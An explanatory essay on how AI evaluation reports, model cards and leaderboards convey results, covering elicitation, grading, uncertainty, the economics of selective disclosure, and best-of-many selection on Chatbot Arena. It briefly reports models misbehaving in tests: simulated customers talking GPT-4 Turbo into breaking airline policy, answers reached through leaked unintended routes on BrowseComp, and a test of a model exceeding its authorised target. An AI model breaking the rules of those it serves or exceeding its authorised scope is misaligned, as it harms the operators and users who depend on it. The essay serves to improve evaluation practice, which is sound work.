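# How AI evaluation reports convey findings to readers who cannot see the tests

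## What an evaluation produces and what a report keeps

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers run evaluations before and after they release a model. Regulators, customers, researchers and journalists rely on the results to judge whether the model is dangerous, worth buying, or better than its rivals. Hardly any of them see the test questions or the model's answers. They read an evaluation report, whose writer has seen more of the test than they have. The report may be a 150-page document or one line in a table.

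The developer, the company that trained the model, has the fullest view. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test the model themselves or examine the developer's evidence, and they usually see only what the developer lets them see. Government institutes do similar work. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI could run the model without the developer's help because anyone can download it. Readers have the most limited view. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports, and says that consistent practices for making evaluations valid and transparent "are only beginning to emerge".

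Evaluation reports vary with who writes them. A developer publishes a model report, also called a model card or system card, alongside a new model. An evaluator may publish its own findings. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, reported that one pre-release model beat every other model it had tested on a set of virology questions, and specified which of two pre-release versions the score came from. An evaluator may also review a developer's report without repeating the tests, so the reader gets one organisation's judgment of another's evidence. The shortest form is the leaderboard entry, which lists a model's name and score, sometimes with a label for the test conditions, as on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

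The model report began as a much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a "model card", a record of one or two pages covering who built the model, what it was and was not for, how the developer had tested it, and how its error rates varied between groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues had in mind commercial face-recognition systems, whose higher error rates on darker-skinned women came to light only after the systems were in use. Their two sample cards described a detector of smiles and a detector of toxic comments. Each of these models does one task, so a table of error rates covers much of what a buyer needs. A general-purpose language model does many more tasks, and developers now use the card to argue that a model is safe enough to release. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude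 Opus 4.5*, contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies described tests without giving the results.

### From a claim about risk to a published sentence

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. That question is too vague to test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives a worked example that narrows "novice" to a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom laboratory technique is a major barrier. The developer can then choose something to measure that is relevant to that barrier, such as whether the model can work out why a virology experiment failed. Evaluators call this the measurement construct. Choosing it also means deciding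 what to leave out, which here is everything the group would need besides advice. A careful writer makes that limit clear, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does when it describes its virology test as measuring relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

The items, or individual questions, come next. Evaluators often take them from an existing benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and may use only part of it. Beam's virology score, for example, covers the text-only questions of a benchmark that also uses images. The reader rarely sees the items, sometimes for good reason. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to withhold questions that would instruct an attacker. It also advises withholding part of any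 test set, since published questions end up in the training data of later models. It asks evaluators to explain instead how they built and checked the questions.

Evaluators then turn to elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra training and a computing budget to bring out the model's ability on a test. The same group's longer guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final run. The evaluator should not look at the final questions before that run. Tuning on them inflates the score, while too little tuning lowers it. Evaluators try many settings and discard most of them. Under the guidance, they should record what they dropped and why, but readers don't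 see that record when the report gives only the final configuration or leaves out even that.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, can depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and carries information from one step to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once the harness let it retain its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a later model two scores, 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, says that without its elicitation, a capability claim "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

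The final run produces a transcript of every attempt, which records what the model received, what it wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. For an agent, a model that works through a task in steps with tools, one transcript can contain thousands of actions. Evaluators cannot read everything, so they sample. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling, among others, runs that barely passed and successes that took suspiciously few steps. The grader reduces each transcript to a mark, often just pass or fail, and this loses more information than any other step in the process.

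In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a simulated airline help desk. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions, database errors, and reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. Without those tasks, the average rate at which a model succeeds on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that rise was inevitable, because the search for faults began with tasks that nearly every model had failed, and removing such tasks raises the average. The finding therefore depends on the researchers' subsequent manual check of each question. The transcripts also showed differences between models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the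 airline's policy roughly four times as often.

Grading takes more judgment than readers might guess from a percentage. A script can mark multiple-choice answers, but written answers need experts or a second language model with a marking scheme, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders favour models from their own family. Even a right answer may not count if the model reached it by an unintended route. Anthropic later corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check found 11 such answers on BrowseComp, a web-browsing test. The company reran those problems with the leaks removed, the model got 8 right again, and the score for a team of agents fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single-agent score, it found three such answers, marked them wrong without a rerun, and re-verified only the best-scoring configuration. The changes are tiny, but the company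 applied two different rules to the same problem, and readers know this only because it published the correction.

The marks add up to a score, which means little without a measure of uncertainty. The AAIMES Network calculates that if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. The interval allows for the luck of drawing those 100 questions rather than others like them. Another model that scores 87 may be no better. Perfect scores need the same caution. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model had exceeded its authorised target "in 0% of cases" in a new test, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. Zero in 20 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 14%; for zero in 300 runs, the upper limit is about 1%. OpenAI's sentence omits the number of runs and doesn't make clear whether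 Astra also ran without safeguards.

A score also needs a baseline, a comparison figure from human experts or an earlier model. How the baseline was measured matters too. On a second Beam test, which covers knowledge about human pathogens, the human baseline comes from experts who answered subsets of questions matched to their specialities. People do better in their own field, so this baseline is probably higher than the same experts would have scored on the full test.

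In a model report, the developer decides what the score means. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to set in advance the score that would "rule out" a dangerous capability. In one of their invented examples, that is any score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates. In another, a model averages 47.3% under standard elicitation and 63.7% with more tools and instructions, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. If the 60% threshold were applied to this model, the developer could rule out the capability based on the first score but would owe the public further tests based on the second.

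The last step is the summary sentence that most people see. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) concludes that the model "does not cross" the company's threshold for automated AI research because it is less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. That conclusion summarizes many tests and depends on a separate judgment about Mythos 5. The summary on chemical and biological weapons keeps more of the doubt. It describes the model's help to people without existing ability as "limited" and says that how much the model might speed up experts is uncertain.

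Journalists then shorten the sentence again. After Astra's launch, many outlets compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The two figures came from different harnesses, and Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the comparison and acknowledged that TNW's own launch story had left out the caveat.

### How much "passed" is worth

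Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the developer then reports that it passed a test for the danger. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the new estimate depend on how often dangerous models and safe models would each pass. Say the test flags 90% of dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. Then 10% of dangerous models pass, as do 90% of safe ones:

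P(dangerous | passed) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7%

Now suppose that the evaluator made little effort at elicitation, so that the test flags only 30% of dangerous models. The false alarms stay at 10%:

P(dangerous | passed) = (0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.14 / 0.86 ≈ 16%

The developer can truthfully write the same sentence in both cases, but it should nearly settle the question if elicitation was strong and hardly change the reader's estimate if it was weak. A reader who cannot tell which test the developer ran, and considers each equally likely, should lower the estimate from 20% to 10%. This assumes that the developer's silence about elicitation is not itself evidence, a question for the theory of disclosure. A weak test is more informative when it flags the model, which would have raised the estimate from 20% to 43%.

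These rates are invented. Real ones are hard to get, because measuring them would require models already known to be dangerous or safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests are in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". If that is right, a reader with no information about elicitation should lean towards the higher figure.

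### Faults in the report and faults in the test

The unreported elicitation in this example is a missing detail, a fact that the writer knew and the reader needed. A longer report can fix that, but not selection among results, where the writer documents every published figure fully and accurately but picked those figures from a larger set because they looked good. McCaslin and colleagues give examples from ordinary capability tests, where companies have tried several variants of a model on a benchmark or compared their own model with rivals' outdated scores. To detect selection, the reader has to know what else the developer ran. A third fault is an interpretation that goes beyond the evidence. For example, a developer might publish every result of a virology quiz and conclude that its model could not help anyone make a weapon. This fault is the easiest of the three to catch from outside,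 because the reader has both the figures and the conclusion and can see that the figures don't support the conclusion.

All of these are faults of reporting, and a report can avoid them even when the test behind it is bad. McCaslin and colleagues say that a model report can satisfy their checklist even if its evaluations are "highly flawed". A fully documented 20.8% on τ-Bench Airline would have been an honest account of a test in which half the tasks were broken. An excellent test can also reach the public as a single line. Good reporting helps outsiders notice a bad test, but often not enough. The τ-Bench faults were found in the transcripts, and so was a flaw that *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes, in which an agent's instructions contained actual questions from the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want developers to release transcripts by default, with restricted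 access where trade secrets or privacy are at stake. Where access is restricted, independent evaluators could read the transcripts, and everyone else would read what the evaluators wrote about them.

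## What a reader can infer from a disclosed result and from silence

The estimate of a 10% chance of danger, for a model that passed a test of unknown strength, was based on the assumption that the developer's silence about elicitation is uninformative. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when that kind of assumption is wrong. In their models, a sender can prove what it knows or keep quiet, and a receiver must decide what to believe before acting. Here the sender is a developer that wants readers to think its model is safe, and the receiver is anyone who reads the report.

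### Why silence can give the sender away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out the basic argument for sellers who know more than buyers about their goods. Milgrom's buyers expect that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product. The same reasoning applies to a model's danger level. Suppose there are five equally likely levels, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very dangerous). The developer has measured the level and can either publish it with proof or publish nothing. It wants the reader's estimate to be as low as possible.

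An unsuspicious reader would assume that a silent developer is at the average level, 3. A developer at level 1 or 2 then does better by publishing. Once readers expect those developers to publish, they can infer that a silent developer is at level 3, 4 or 5, which average 4. A developer at level 3 then gains by publishing too, so readers must revise their estimate again.

| Levels still silent | What readers take silence to mean | Levels that gain by publishing |
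|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1, 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | none |

In the end, only the developer at level 5 stays silent, and it gains nothing by doing so because readers infer its level from the silence. Economists call this result unraveling. Readers learn every developer's level without a law requiring disclosure, because each developer wants to avoid being mistaken for a worse one.

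The same reasoning applies to elicitation. A pass implied a 2.7% chance of danger if elicitation was strong and 16% if it was weak. A developer that had used strong elicitation would want readers to know. If the argument holds, a reader who finds nothing about elicitation should assume it was weak and put the chance of danger at 16%, rather than average the two cases.

The argument holds only if several conditions are met. Readers must be able to verify what the developer publishes, or a developer at level 5 could claim to be at level 1. They must also know that the developer has a result. Publishing must not harm the developer apart from its effect on the reader's estimate. Suppose the report would give away a trade secret, and the developer considers that as bad as a rise of 0.6 in the estimate. When silence means 4.5, publishing would improve the estimate for a developer at level 4 by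 only 0.5, so that developer stays silent and the process stops there. Readers must also be sceptical of silence, and developers must expect them to be. If readers keep taking silence to mean 3, developers at levels 4 and 5 can stay silent indefinitely and be taken for average.

### When the sender may have nothing to disclose

Even perfectly rational readers can fail to learn the truth if they don't know whether a result exists. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, trace the theory of why senders get away with concealment to a 1985 paper by Dye. Suppose half of developers have never run the test and cannot prove it, and whether a developer has run it is unrelated to how dangerous its model is. A developer that reports nothing may then simply have no result to report.

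Try the guess that developers at levels 4 and 5 stay silent and that those at levels 1 to 3 publish. Developers without a result make up 0.5 of the total, and their average level is 3. Each level accounts for a fifth of the developers that do have a result, or 0.1 of the total. The average level among all silent developers is therefore:

(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 5) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.4 / 0.7 ≈ 3.43

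This estimate produces an equilibrium, meaning that no developer gains by changing its behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. A developer at level 3 gets an estimate of 3 by publishing, which is better than the 3.43 it would get by staying silent, and developers at levels 1 and 2 gain even more. Publishing would raise the estimate from 3.43 to 4 for a developer at level 4 and to 5 for one at level 5, so both stay silent. In the alternatives, some developer would gain by switching. If only level 5 stayed silent, readers would estimate about 3.33 from silence, and the developer at level 4 would stay silent too. If levels 3, 4 and 5 all stayed silent, the estimate would be about 3.38, and the developer at level 3 would do better to publish.

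Five in seven of the silent developers have not tested their models and so have no result to hide. Readers still raise their estimate for these models from 3 to 3.43, because other silent developers are concealing bad results. A developer that knows its model is at level 5 gets the same estimate of 3.43, so it gains the most from silence.

Silence hides a bad result better when more developers have no result to report. If only 10% had none, readers would infer an average level of about 4.29 from silence, so a developer at level 4 would publish and only those at level 5 would hide their results. Once the share with no result passes one in six, a developer at level 4 would also stay silent. A public record of which tests took place would therefore help readers even if it gave no scores. A right to leave a joint evaluation without notice, which the companies in the Frontier Risk Report had,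 leaves readers unsure whether a silent developer has a result.

The inference about elicitation also weakens if silence can have an innocent explanation. Suppose that half of the developers with strong elicitation leave out the details for a reason such as lack of space, and that those with weak elicitation never mention them. A reader who sees a pass and no details should then put the chance of danger at about 12%, compared with 10% for a reader who ignores the silence and 16% for one who takes it as proof of weak elicitation.

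### When the report gives only a pass or a fail

In the cases so far, the developer has either published the exact level or published nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, studied a sender who can choose what to look for but must report everything found. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. Both start out believing there is a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor must by law report all the findings, but can influence the judge by choosing how to investigate.

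Replace the prosecutor with a developer and the judge with a regulator. The prior probability that a model is safe is 30%, and the regulator approves a model if that probability reaches 50%. Without a test, it approves nothing. With a perfect test, it approves the 30% of models that are safe. The developer can do better with a test that all safe models pass and that 3/7 of unsafe models also pass:

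P(pass) = 0.30 + 0.70 × 3/7 = 0.60

P(safe | pass) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50

The regulator now approves 60% of models, twice as many as with the perfect test. Every report is true, and the regulator knows exactly how lenient the test is. The developer cannot raise this figure further, because at least half of the approved models must be safe and only 30% of all models are.

This test doesn't make the regulator's decisions any more accurate. If the regulator refused every model, it would be right in 70% of cases. With the test, it correctly refuses the 40% of models that fail and makes the right decision on half of the 60% that pass, which also comes to 70%. A reader who didn't know the design and took "passed" to mean "safe" would be wrong in half of the cases where a model passed.

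The result depends on commitment, which in this literature means that the sender fixes the test and the reporting rule before learning the outcome, the receiver knows both, and the sender cannot depart from them afterwards. Suppose instead that the developer could hide a failure and try once more, with the second attempt independent of the first. About 67% of unsafe models would then pass at least once. A regulator who knew this would put the chance that a passing model is safe at 39% and refuse to approve it, leaving the developer worse off than under commitment.

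McCaslin and colleagues recommend this kind of commitment when they advise setting a "rule out" score in advance. This stops a developer from moving the pass mark after seeing the model's score, but the developer could still choose a mark that many unsafe models would reach.

Committing to one test may also not be enough if the developer can run others in private. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, analyse a sender that announces a first experiment and reports it honestly, then may run more and publish only the outcomes it likes. They have in mind drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run more after a drug is approved. Sponsors have a legal duty to report results, but they met the one-year deadline for only 40.9% of 4,209 trials in a study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre that Dai and colleagues cite.

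Whether hidden tests matter depends on what the sender could still gain. In the example with a single approval decision, the developer has all it wants once a model passes, so a further test cannot improve the outcome. Dai and colleagues' example has three possible responses, which the sender values at 0, 2 and 3. In the regulator's case, these could be refusal, a restricted release once the probability of safety reaches one third, and a full release at two thirds. With a 30% prior, the developer's best public test passes all safe models and 6/7 of unsafe ones. A pass raises the probability of safety to exactly one third, so the 90% of models that pass get a restricted release.

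The developer now has a reason to keep testing, because it can privately run a decisive test and publish the result only if the model proves safe, which would win a full release. If the regulator believes that half of developers do this, a pass with no second result makes the model look less safe. Half of the safe models would have come with a second result, so the probability of safety falls to 20% and the regulator refuses even a restricted release. It refuses a developer that ran no second test as well as one that hid its result.

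Dai and colleagues show that this problem arises only when receivers are unsure how many extra experiments the sender could have run. If receivers know the maximum is three, the sender can run three experiments that reveal nothing and publish them all to prove it has hidden nothing. An outsider who certified the number of tests would give readers some of the same reassurance without seeing the scores.

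### Choosing among results after seeing them

A developer with many results can publish only the best ones, rather than all or none. Farina and colleagues build on Milgrom's model to distinguish this selection from plain concealment. In their model, a sender sees N pieces of evidence and can show at most K of them.

The evidence consists of lettered balls from an urn, which is equally likely to be red or yellow. In the red urn, 45% of the balls carry an A, 25% a B, 20% a C and 10% a D. The yellow urn has the same percentages in reverse order. The sender wants the receiver to believe the urn is red. It cannot forge a ball, but it can choose which to show.

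Suppose the receiver sees a single A. If the sender had only one ball, the probability that the urn is red is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If the sender picked the best of ten, it would almost always find an A in a red urn, but it would also find one 65% of the time in a yellow urn. The probability that the urn is red then drops to 60%. With the best of fifty, it is barely above the 50% the receiver started with. How strongly an A suggests a red urn therefore depends on how many balls the sender chose from, which the receiver can't tell from the A alone.

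The size of the pool changes the meaning of a mediocre result even more. If the sender has only one ball, a B makes red slightly more likely than yellow, at 56%. If the B is the best of ten, the probability of red is below 1%, because a red urn would nearly always have supplied an A. A larger pool therefore doesn't always leave the receiver worse off. In Farina and colleagues' theory, when the sender can show three balls, the receiver learns more if the sender chooses them from ten than if it has only those three. This is because a sender with a yellow urn often cannot find three good balls among ten, though it usually can among fifty. In theory, letting the sender show more balls from the same pool always helps the receiver.

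Receivers in this model know the size of the pool, but readers of a report usually don't. Several recent papers study receivers who lack this information. According to *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026), Rappoport has shown that receivers respond less favourably to a sender they expect to have more information. By that logic, a report of three good results from a developer with a large testing team deserves more suspicion than the same report from one that could afford only a few tests.

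A sender who discloses some bad results may still have left out others. In Gao's *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the sender's best strategy is roughly to claim a better state of affairs than the true one, then publish a large body of data that looks as it would if the claim were true. Such data include some poor results, because a perfect record would look suspicious. Readers cannot verify omissions or tell how much data the sender started with, although they do better when the most informative outcomes clearly separate one state from another. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* reaches a contrasting conclusion, using different assumptions about which equilibrium the players settle on.

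Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, considers a rule under which a sender that publishes one experiment must also publish every experiment it ran before that one. The sender can still stop reporting when results turn bad, but it can't skip a bad result and publish a later good one.

All of these receivers understand the sender's motives, but Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, look at receivers who average whatever they see. Suppose that one finding in five has the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, for a true average of 5. If one advocate publishes only 9s and the other publishes the same number of 4s, the reader arrives at 6.5, even though every finding is true and both sides are equally represented.

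Cao and Sun's remedy gives each side equal space before anyone knows the results and ties each slot to a particular study. If the owner withholds the study, its slot stays empty. The advocate of the higher figure then fills a fifth of its slots, the other advocate fills four fifths, and the average returns to 5. This requires an opponent with its own evidence, which a developer reporting on its own model usually doesn't have. But assigning space to a test before its result is known would still make an omission visible.

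Choosing which results to disclose has a large effect only when individual results are informative. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) compares evaluators who see a fixed set of facts about a person with evaluators who see a smaller set chosen in that person's favour. The expected benefit of choosing the facts shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows, provided the person doesn't know beforehand which ones matter, because any small group of facts then reveals very little. Developers are rarely that uncertain about test scores, since they know before running a test whether a higher or lower score is favourable.

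### How people respond to silence and selection

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unraveling in the laboratory with a game close to the five-level example. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who had to guess it. Receivers earned more from accurate guesses and senders earned more from high ones, so 5 was the best number for a sender to show. Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. How much they withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers guessed too high when the number was withheld, unless they had repeated feedback, so it made sense for senders to hide low numbers.

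Partial disclosure doesn't seem to make receivers more sceptical either. In another laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. They disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected that disclosing only one attribute would make receivers suspicious, but receivers did not become more sceptical.

Farina and colleagues ran their urn game with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. The sender held a pool of balls and could show the receiver up to one or up to three of them. The pool was either no larger than that limit or contained 10 or 50 balls, and everyone knew its size. The receiver then gave a probability that the urn was red. Each student played 30 rounds in a fixed role, with new pairings every round, and afterwards saw the colour of the urn and all the balls the sender had held. The analysis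 covers the last 15 rounds, when the players had some experience.

Senders who could have shown everything showed 66% of what they could when the limit was one ball and 63% when it was three, compared with at least 78% and 73% in theory. Senders with 10 or 50 balls to choose from showed 95% to 100% of the number allowed, and mostly chose their best balls. Requiring this second group to show as many balls as the limit allowed would have changed very little.

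Receivers partly allowed for this. Their average guess on seeing a single A fell from 82% when the sender had one ball to 64% when the sender had fifty. But Farina and colleagues found that, for equally good messages, guesses fell only about two thirds as much as they should have between the smallest pool and fifty balls. They based the expected drop on how the students playing senders actually behaved, so the shortfall can't be explained just by receivers expecting some honesty.

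Silence and selection misled receivers by similar amounts. When the sender could have shown everything but showed nothing, receivers' guesses were too high by about 10 points out of 100 with one ball and 15 with three. When the sender filled the available space with balls chosen from a larger pool, guesses were too high by 5 to 12 points. Selection caused more error overall because it occurred in nearly every round. It may also be harder to notice in practice, since a page full of good results has no visible gap.

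Farina and colleagues identify a group of senders who were more honest than their incentives encouraged them to be. They showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, apparently to avoid misleading the receiver. In the version with three balls from fifty, they made up 17% of senders and earned about 51 points a round, against 65 for those who played close to the theory. Because of this group, what senders showed had a correlation of 0.39 with the colour of the urn for a receiver who interpreted it perfectly, above the predicted 0.22. For actual receivers, the correlation was only 0.15. Students playing for about $30 may be more scrupulous than a company with a product to sell. The receivers also knew how many results the sender had to choose from, which readers of evaluation reports do not.

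In medicine, researchers have been able to compare the published record with the full one. Drug companies had to register their antidepressant trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, whether or not a journal published them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs with the medical literature. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment.

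A doctor who read the journals would have found that 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared successful. The rate in the FDA's files was 51%. The drugs' measured benefit was also about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. Their comparison also does not show how far doctors discounted what they read.

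Scepticism about silence would have corrected only part of the error. A doctor who knew that 74 trials existed could have counted all 23 unpublished ones as failures and calculated a success rate of 65%. That is still well above 51%, because the doctor would have counted the 11 published trials with rewritten conclusions as successes, with no missing result to raise suspicion.

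## Chatbot Arena: reporting the best of many tested variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard of language models. Developers can privately test many unreleased variants of a model there and then release one, and the leaderboard shows a score only for the one they release. Visitors can't count the variants that were tested but not released, whereas a doctor with access to the FDA's files could count the antidepressant trials that never reached a journal. In 2025, the leaderboard's operator and a group of researchers argued in public about how much this practice inflates scores.

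### From votes to a rating

A university collaboration called LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. The operator later took the name LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

A simple count of wins would penalise models that happened to face strong opponents. The operator instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. Leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

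P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes, and one with a 15-point lead about 52%. Two models can be compared even if they have never been matched directly, as long as a chain of common opponents links them.

Each rating has a standard error, the typical size of the random error from having a limited number of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the paper at the centre of the dispute, gives it as about 347/√n points after n votes between evenly matched models. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and just over 6 after 3,000. The leaderboard publishes a confidence interval with each rating and accounts for overlaps between these intervals when ranking models.

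### Llama 4 and the private variants

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. A different version, listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The leaderboard's operator released more than 2,000 of that version's battles, in which it gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder (2025) reported. The downloadable version did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

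Meta described its Llama 4 entry as a chat-optimised version it had experimented with. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry experimental. But Meta had not explained that the tested model was different from the one it released for free. Chatbot Arena's operator said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025).

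The score was accurate, but many readers attributed it to the wrong model. They could discover this mistake by trying the public version. If a developer instead tests several variants and releases the exact one that scored best, readers can't detect the selection this way, because the public model is the one that earned the score.

To find out how much private testing took place, Singh and colleagues used a script to collect 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and ask the anonymous models to identify themselves. They collected their own data because the operator's public data omits private battles. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They could not identify the developers of another 14 models and found no private variants from academic laboratories.

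These counts are approximate, because a model can give the wrong answer about its origin. Some of the operator's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by name. The collection period also covered the run-up to Llama 4, which may exaggerate Meta's lead over developers that were not preparing a launch. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so their count shows that Meta could have chosen a variant by its score, but not that it did. Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

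### How far the best of ten overstates a rating

Suppose a developer tests ten variants, each with a true rating of 1,400. The measured ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 10 points, which corresponds to about 1,200 votes per variant. The developer releases the variant with the highest measured rating.

The best rating is below some value x only if all ten ratings are. If F(x) is the chance that one rating is below x, the chance for the best of ten is F(x)^10. Setting this to one half gives the median:

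F(x)^10 = 0.5, so F(x) = 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.933

A normally distributed rating has a 93.3% chance of falling below a point 1.50 standard errors above its true value. Half the time, then, the best of ten exceeds the true rating by more than 1.50 standard errors. The average excess is slightly larger, because occasional large errors pull it up. With φ and Φ as the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, it is:

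∫ z × 10 φ(z) Φ(z)^9 dz ≈ 1.54 standard errors

The released variant therefore gets a score of about 1,415 on average, 15 points above its true rating, even though every vote is genuine. The same calculation for other numbers of variants gives:

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in standard errors | Average excess in points | Chance that a 95% interval misses the true rating |
|---|---|---|---|
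| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 22% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 72% |

The last column shows why the published confidence interval doesn't solve the problem. An ordinary interval allows for random error in one rating, but not for someone choosing the rating because its error was favourable.

If the leaderboard published the number of variants tested, readers could correct for the selection. A score of 1,415 would suggest a true rating of 1,415 for a model tested once, about 1,400 for the best of ten variants and about 1,395 for the best of 27. Without that number, readers can't tell which estimate to use, just as a receiver in the urn game could not interpret an A without knowing how many balls the sender had. Selection can also put models in the wrong order. A rival with a true rating of 1,410 that entered only once would, on average, rank below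 the best of ten variants with true ratings of about 1,400. Singh and colleagues produced the same kind of reversal in a simulation of two model families.

They also tested the effect on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the Canadian developer Cohere. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical copies should differ by about 12 on average. But a developer that can choose which score to publish can still benefit from this noise by publishing the higher one.

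### When the variants really differ

Developers' variants usually differ in quality because they have different training data or settings. Suppose the ten true ratings are normally distributed around 1,400 with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4. On average, the highest measured rating will be about 34 points above 1,400 (1.54 × 22.4).

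Most of that gain is real. Random error accounts for one fifth of the variance in the scores (10² / (20² + 10²)) and, on average, one fifth of the winner's lead. The published score therefore overstates the chosen variant's true rating by about 7 points, compared with 15 when the variants were equally good. The remaining 27 or so points reflect a better model.

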